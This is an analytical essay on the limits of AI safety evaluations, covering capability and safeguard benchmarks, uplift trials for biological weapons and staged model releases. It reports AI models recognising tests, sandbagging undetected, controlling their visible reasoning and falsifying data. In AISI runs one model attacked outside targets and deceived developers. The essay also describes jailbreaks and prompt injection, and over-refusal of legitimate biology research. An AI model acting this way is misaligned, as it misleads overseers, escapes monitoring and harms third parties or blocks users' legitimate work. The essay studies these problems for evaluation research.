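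Engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. But 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count an insult and a recipe for poison as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their scale.

As one remedy, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a large sample of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of queries and hateful ones 0.14%. The model would therefore give an unsafe answer to a self-harm request roughly once in 90,000 queries, and to a hateful request once in 15,000. This method works well for everyday harms but poorly for catastrophic misuse,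 where one determined attacker matters more than the average user.

Yu and colleagues also want benchmark designers to state what they leave out, search more openly for unknown failures, justify their severity scales and check their measures against real use. Their review gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as those developers rely on, so the percentages describe the research literature better than they describe the tests behind release decisions.

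The tests behind release decisions have some of the same problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models developed against earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were therefore bound to do worse on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

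A safety score also depends on how testers count repeated attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks on average in OpenAI's internal tests. The security startup Gray Swan used a different set of attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one attempt would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

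### Why a capability score is a lower bound

Completing a new task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have worded the request badly, allowed too little time or given it poor tools. Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, makes the model look less capable than it is.

The jump from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite for GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024, but such large gaps still occur. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Anyone who had seen only the standard result would have badly underestimated the model. OpenAI's software let the model keep its earlier reasoning between requests. The run with OpenAI's software also cost less, $19,000 instead of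 $26,000.

Safeguards can also lower a capability score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outsiders tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters refused some of their prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search for it. These scores measure the product that ordinary users get, but they provide little evidence of what someone could do after stealing the weights or defeating the filters.

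Contamination usually raises scores. A model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory, so its score overstates how well it would handle new problems. This error makes a model look too dangerous on a capability test but too safe on a safeguard test, where it may have learned to refuse only the jailbreaks in the test.

The usual remedy for memorized answers is a new test. OpenAI assembled 20 recent flaws to check Astra's ExploitBench score, and Astra again did far better than Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized.

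A perfect score is also a lower bound on the model's ability, because the test has no harder tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had expected the cybersecurity test to hold "for a lot longer". Once a model has passed every available test of an ability, its developer can no longer use those tests to argue that the model is below a threshold.

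A model that succeeds on a test may still fail in the world. For example, a real network may have many staff watching for intruders, which a test network may lack. Success on a test sets a lower bound on the model's ability only for that kind of task, and experts still have to judge how much harm that ability would allow.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that OpenAI's GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and that in 48% it reasoned about how its work would be graded. Apollo said it could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than elsewhere.

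The rates have risen since. OpenAI reported that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because Apollo had only three days for its tests and the rates of awareness were high, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

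Awareness was less common when the test looked like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Astra and Sol continue them, and simulated the responses of the tools they used. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, but the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

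OpenAI's next model is even harder to test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra while scoring about the same on most alignment tests (reported in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This conclusion would follow if awareness makes a model behave better in tests, but how much it does is uncertain.

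Anthropic has also had trouble with models recognising tests. It decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations of crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that these were tests, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised them even when it said nothing. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings, and the model appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

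The reported rates also depend on what testers count. In research on models that reason about grading, reward or monitoring, OpenAI described a model that referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". A model that tries to please a grader may not believe the situation is artificial, but may still behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

The previous section's hypothetical test catches 70% of dangerous models. If half of all dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well during it, it would catch only 35%, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous would rise from 3.6% to about 7.4%.

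### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it does badly on a test on purpose, which Barnett and Thiergart feared a model with harmful aims might do. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The AI publication Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked.

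Williams is well placed to judge, but he was expressing a suspicion. OpenAI's experiments show that GPT-6.2 Astra can underperform when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Its very high cybersecurity scores also suggest that it isn't underperforming by much in that field. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of sandbagging when Astra's results on some biology tests fell slightly, though a small drop can have many ordinary causes.

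Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to detect sandbagging, and Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models had. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about the style or content of their reasoning while they solved a problem. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. This also casts doubt on measurements of evaluation awareness. If the measured rate of awareness falls in a future model, the model may be less aware of tests, or it may just have stopped mentioning them.

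Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning do better. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to both missed almost nothing, although OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires long reasoning should be easier to spot. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the mistake was deliberate.

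### Problems that imperfect tests have caught

Despite these faults, tests have revealed serious problems. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets. Its actions included trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use and inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

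OpenAI's own test of whether Astra would attack surrounding systems during a hard security task had recorded no attacks. Both tests check whether a model oversteps its limits when it is stuck, but anyone who relied on OpenAI's alone would have missed the behaviour AISI found. A second test by different people, with a different kind of temptation, was more useful than further runs of the first would have been.

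AISI qualified its result because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test can still do damage if it is wrong.

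Repeating the same test also shows trends. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, though the two models may differ in awareness as well as honesty. Some trends are unwelcome, such as the decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals to monitors. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

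Testers can fix many of the faults they know about. R-Judge's users can switch to a score that weights safe and unsafe records equally, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets only 0.5. When OpenAI's models reached nearly perfect scores on some safety tests, the company replaced those tests with harder examples from real conversations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that makes alignment tests look more like real deployment.

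Testers can also measure how convincing their tests are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company, and separately examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI checked its simulation of coding work by showing a second model pairs of records and asking which one was real. The second model chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Such checks don't stop models from recognizing tests, but they help readers decide how far to trust a test that finds no misbehavior.

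### What a good score permits one to say

When a test finds no failures, testers can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If a model never fails in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/n. Apollo saw no falsified data in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that bad data would cause, so the failure rate in that situation is probably below 0.015%. A system that handled a million such tasks a day could still fail up to 150 times a day. The limit also applies only to those instructions, since Astra falsified data in some of the runs without the explanation.

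Each kind of test justifies a different claim. After a low capability score, a developer can say that its testers, using stated tools and a stated budget, could not get the model to do something, but not that nobody could. After a good result on a behavioural test, it can say how often the model misbehaved in the tested situations and how often it mentioned being tested. After a good result on a safeguard test, it can say how often specific attacks succeeded within a given number of attempts.

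Claims that a new model is safer than the last one in some particular respect have better support. They require giving both models the same test, making an equal effort to elicit their behaviour, and having some reason to think that neither contamination nor awareness of being tested explains the difference. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol on past coding tasks comes fairly close to this standard. It supports the claim that Astra would overstep its limits less often than Sol in OpenAI's own coding work, but OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

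On September 9, 2026, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to the model's system card, saying that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

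## Controlled experiments on dangerous help and on safeguards

Benchmarks test a model alone, so researchers measure uplift, or how much a model helps people, by running trials. They randomly assign people to work on the same task with either a model or only the internet, then compare the two groups' results. Random assignment should make the groups roughly equal in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

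Most public trials concern biological weapons. Researchers can't ethically let participants make one, so participants instead write plans or do laboratory work with harmless materials.

### Trials of written plans

One of the earliest trials appears in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. It randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 for tasks covering the steps of creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

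Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) collected the public trials in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* and expressed their results as a ratio: the average score of people with the model divided by the average score of people without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model didn't help. These are the trials for which they could give a ratio, including one by RAND, an American research organisation:

| Trial | Participants | Task | Ratio | Statistically significant |
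|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models from 2023 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 100 people | Research for creating a biological threat | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Plan how to acquire biological weapons | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, later trial: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Same | 1.5 | No |
| Same trial: Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | Same | 1.7 | No |
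| Same trial: Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Same | 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Reconstruct a virus | 1.32 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Same | 1.82 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | Same | 1.97 | Not stated |

Anthropic's stronger models helped more on both tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next on the same kind of plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants, and notes that Anthropic's results contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections.

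One of Anthropic's trials, on acquiring an infectious virus, had eight people in each group and found no significant difference between them. Groups this small can easily miss a real effect. If nobody in a control group of eight succeeds at a pass-or-fail task, at least four of the eight people with a model must succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

A higher score doesn't mean a plan would work. Anthropic found critical mistakes in even the best plan from an early trial. In a 2026 trial that it reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without one. The difference was significant, but none of their plans was fully viable.

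Amazon has run the largest trial of written plans, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The 527 participants planned attacks with one of these four kinds of weapon. None were experts, though most had a little training in a relevant science. Some used only a search engine, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

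Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Good instruction from the model didn't reliably produce a better plan. Graders rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases in the chemical part of the trial and 19% in the biological part, yet neither part showed material uplift.

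Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when researchers test many at once. This made uplift hard to find, so the radiological finding is more convincing than the three negative ones. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the correction can hide real risks. They argue that researchers running safety trials should worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priority in behavioural research.

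In November 2026, the developer Reflection compared its new model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, instead of with the internet. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection warned that the study was not statistically significant and included no laboratory work. The comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one more release adds danger, but the baseline rises with each new model, as it does under OpenAI's clause on rivals.

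### Novices in a laboratory

Growing cells and assembling DNA take manual skills that a written plan doesn't test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research group Active Site, tested these skills in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

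The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing particles of a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

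The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also grew its cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74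 to 2.62 times.

So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

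For results like this, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large an increase would matter and claim safety only if the data rule out an increase of that size. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a worrying effect. For the main outcome, the Active Site data rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

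Still, the result was informative because biologists and skilled forecasters had expected a different one, predicting completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

### Why benchmarks promised more

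Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants could use o3 and several comparable models but still did poorly, which needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that beginners didn't make full use of the models. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although judging cells by eye was part of the work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows a manual skill better than text can. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

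Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a trial that involved no manual work. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On tasks like these, a benchmark score overstates what a novice will achieve with the model.

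The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which weakens the comparison. Ten participants did most of the written tasks, switching between working with and without models, and a few found some of the questions online. These flaws probably don't account for a fourfold difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two trials that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

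Wrong advice is another reason for the poor laboratory results. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. Active Site's analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so most of them seemed to have failed at the manual work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. Only 29 therefore had a chance of success in the laboratory, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The others might not have done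 as well with the right pieces, since people who choose correctly may also be better with their hands. But lack of manual skill explains much less of the failure than it seemed to.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift even if beginners were no better in the laboratory.

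Benchmarks can also understate what a model makes possible. Many allow only one answer, whereas a real user can ask follow-up questions, compare several models and connect them to other tools. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark combining biology with software, on which leading models match or exceed experts. In a real laboratory, one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. A person with access to such equipment would need less practice than Active Site's volunteers did.

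### What the null result leaves open

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading an AI safety test like any scientific experiment, by checking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The Active Site trial supports the claim that models from mid-2025 gave beginners at most modest help with laboratory work over eight weeks, but not the general claim that AI is useless for making biological weapons.

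The trial's most obvious limitation is that its models are now old. It ended about 15 months before OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and Active Site's participants had access to even GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The tests of the newer model were quite different. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measured how much of a laboratory project the model could carry out by itself in simulation, including changing the DNA of three harmless organisms. This test reflects current abilities better than the 2025 trial does, but a simulation may leave out the practical difficulties that stopped the novices.

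Trials like Active Site's will probably always lag behind new models. According to METR's account, the trial cost $1.9 million and four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks. In the meantime, companies would release models on weaker evidence and tighten the safeguards if a trial later revealed a problem. This works for models on a company's own servers but not for open-weight models.

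The choice of participants also matters, because people with laboratory experience can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, so they may gain more from a model. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as students', although neither result was conclusive. No public laboratory trial has yet tested models with experienced biologists, who are also closer to being able to do serious harm. METR warns that such a trial would be considerably harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

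Inexperience is not a dependable barrier either. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misusing biology require only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this some support, since more than half of the beginners without a model learned to grow human cells. But a real attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied, and combine the separate tasks into one project, which its participants never had to do.

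Even a large uplift in a trial wouldn't translate directly into attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, but it is plausible because most people who could do more harm with a model have no wish to.

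The trials therefore don't show that companies were wrong to restrict help with biology in 2025. The planning trials suggested a growing danger, and nobody had laboratory evidence at the time. METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, since good filters can take months to develop.

### How well safeguards hold

The best experiment on safeguards would give people the same model with and without its protections and compare what they could do. Amazon came close to this. After its trial found uplift for radiological weapons, the company trained the model against such requests and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that when they repeated the test, the protected model no longer exceeded their thresholds. This is useful evidence because it measures what people achieved, not just how often the model refused. But a model can give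 some help and stay below a strict threshold, and Amazon had recruited its participants for their coursework, not for skill at getting past safeguards.

Most other evidence compares successive models. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Because the models differ in many ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. It may also favour Astra if some of the attacks came from testing earlier models, a bias that OpenAI acknowledged for another set of jailbreaks.

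These rates cover only the first layer of protection. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that screen for cyber abuse, including some that monitor the model's internal activity, and reviews suspicious use afterwards. For accounts it considers high-risk, it makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and checks more of the surrounding conversation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long its expert testers took to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the strength of protection varied between companies.

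The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard is a better measure of how hard an attack would be than a refusal rate. By this measure, safeguards can improve a great deal, and several hours of expert work would be a serious obstacle for many amateurs. But an expert who finds a jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. OpenAI also used automated attackers to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so human hours may become a poor measure of difficulty. AISI published its result in December 2025, and it may not hold for late-2026 models.

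Participants in uplift trials have also tested safeguards incidentally. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models with safeguards on. The models dated from mid-2025, and the participants' test questions may have looked like ordinary study. Even so, the finding suggests that a model can refuse openly malicious requests but give the same information when the request sounds more innocent.

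### Why a refusal rate is not a prevention rate

If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At Sol's rate, the chance would be above 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, but a determined attacker also learns from each failure.

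Monitoring can make repeated attempts much riskier for an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that each refused request has a 20% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. On each attempt against Astra, the attacker has an 8.5% chance of success and about an 18.3% chance of a ban, and otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is 8.5 / (8.5 + 18.3), or about 32%. Against Sol, it would be about 78%. Refusals and bans therefore make each other more effective, as long as the attacker can't simply open another account.

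Adding filters helps less if the same trick gets past all of them. If a second filter caught 90% of the requests that got past Astra's refusals, only 0.85% of requests would get through. If it caught only half, because disguises that work on the model also tend to work on the filter, 4.25% would get through. Testers need to attack the complete system to find out which estimate is closer.

Blocking an attacker also prevents harm only if the model would have made a difference. Let N be the number of people who try to use a model for an attack, b the chance that its safeguards stop each of them from getting help, w the chance that an attack succeeds with the model's help, and o the chance that it succeeds with the next-best tool. Then

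expected attacks prevented = N × b × (w − o)

A refusal test helps estimate b and an uplift trial helps estimate w − o, so neither can replace the other. Suppose that 1,000 people seek a model's help with an attack, that safeguards stop 68% of them, and that 0.5% would succeed with the model's help. If nobody could succeed without the model, the safeguards would prevent 3.4 attacks. If 0.4% would succeed with another tool, the safeguards would prevent 0.7. If people could use an equally capable open-weight model with safeguards as weak as GLM-5.3's, the safeguards would prevent none, whatever their refusal rate.

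All the numbers in this example are invented, and N is the hardest to replace with a real one. Laboratory tests use a fixed list of attacks, so they don't measure how many people attempt real attacks. Safeguards may also deter some people from trying, a benefit that neither refusal tests nor this formula would measure.

### What legitimate users lose

A model that refused everything would score 100% on a jailbreak test but would be useless, so developers also need to measure false refusals, in which a model declines harmless requests.

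Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly blocks legitimate requests. Suppose ten in a million biology requests are malicious, and a filter catches nine of them but also blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 1,100 for each malicious one it catches. This may be justified for a danger as serious as a pandemic, but only if the nine malicious requests could have contributed to one.

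OpenAI has described these drawbacks without quantifying them. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no false-refusal rate. Two days earlier, OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, even some that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Both statements can be true, because the monitors around a model can interrupt more legitimate work even if the model itself refuses fewer harmless requests.

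Few independent studies measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate research, but one biologist published a small comparison in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). He and a colleague asked six models to research a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, gave a score of 85% to the best answers, which came from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model, and 75% to the answer from Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, about twice as much as Opus 5.5's refusal.

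This was a single question with a single judge, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses legitimate work. The biologist also describes earlier refusals as erratic. One version of Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses in the same week. A filter like that can inconvenience researchers without providing much protection.

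## Two staged releases: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Staged releases provide evidence of how people actually used a model, whereas laboratory experiments estimate what people could do with it. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had released the same model immediately. The staged releases of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 are unusually well documented. In each case, the developer feared a specific kind of misuse, held the full model back for months and said what it hoped to do in the meantime.

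### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue almost any opening line with several paragraphs of fluent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version on November 5.

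OpenAI studied the model with outside partners between releases and summarised the findings in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too inaccurate to rely on alone.

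By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On August 22, the computer scientists Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own full-sized version, which had cost about $50,000 in computing time. OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model this strong from the public for about six months. OpenAI held its own version back for another 11 weeks, which can't have added much protection.

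In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Defenders of the delay can say this is because it gave researchers time to build detectors and warn the public, while sceptics can say that few people wanted to misuse GPT-2 in the first place. OpenAI's finding is consistent with both explanations.

The order of the releases gives the sceptics some support. From May, anyone could download the 355-million-parameter version, whose text was nearly as credible as the full model's. If many propagandists had been waiting for such a tool, some would probably have started with the weaker one. However, OpenAI could have missed misuse that nobody discussed or caught, so the lack of reported misuse in those months is only moderate evidence that the danger was small.

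### How Mythos reached the public

Claude Mythos Preview could, without human help, find flaws in software and build exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic gave it first to defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers got a similar model. With this release, outsiders can count what defenders did during the delay as well as what attackers did.

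| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic first has Mythos-class models |
| April 7 | Project Glasswing begins, giving selected defenders Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that limit its cybersecurity abilities |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for all users |
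| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for customers |
| August 14 | The Chinese developer Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected security partners |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |

The February date comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei said that Anthropic had waited until June to have stronger safeguards in place, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors.

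On May 22, Anthropic wrote in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, it released Fable 5, which it had built on Mythos. By June 12, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information on how to conduct a cyberattack, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

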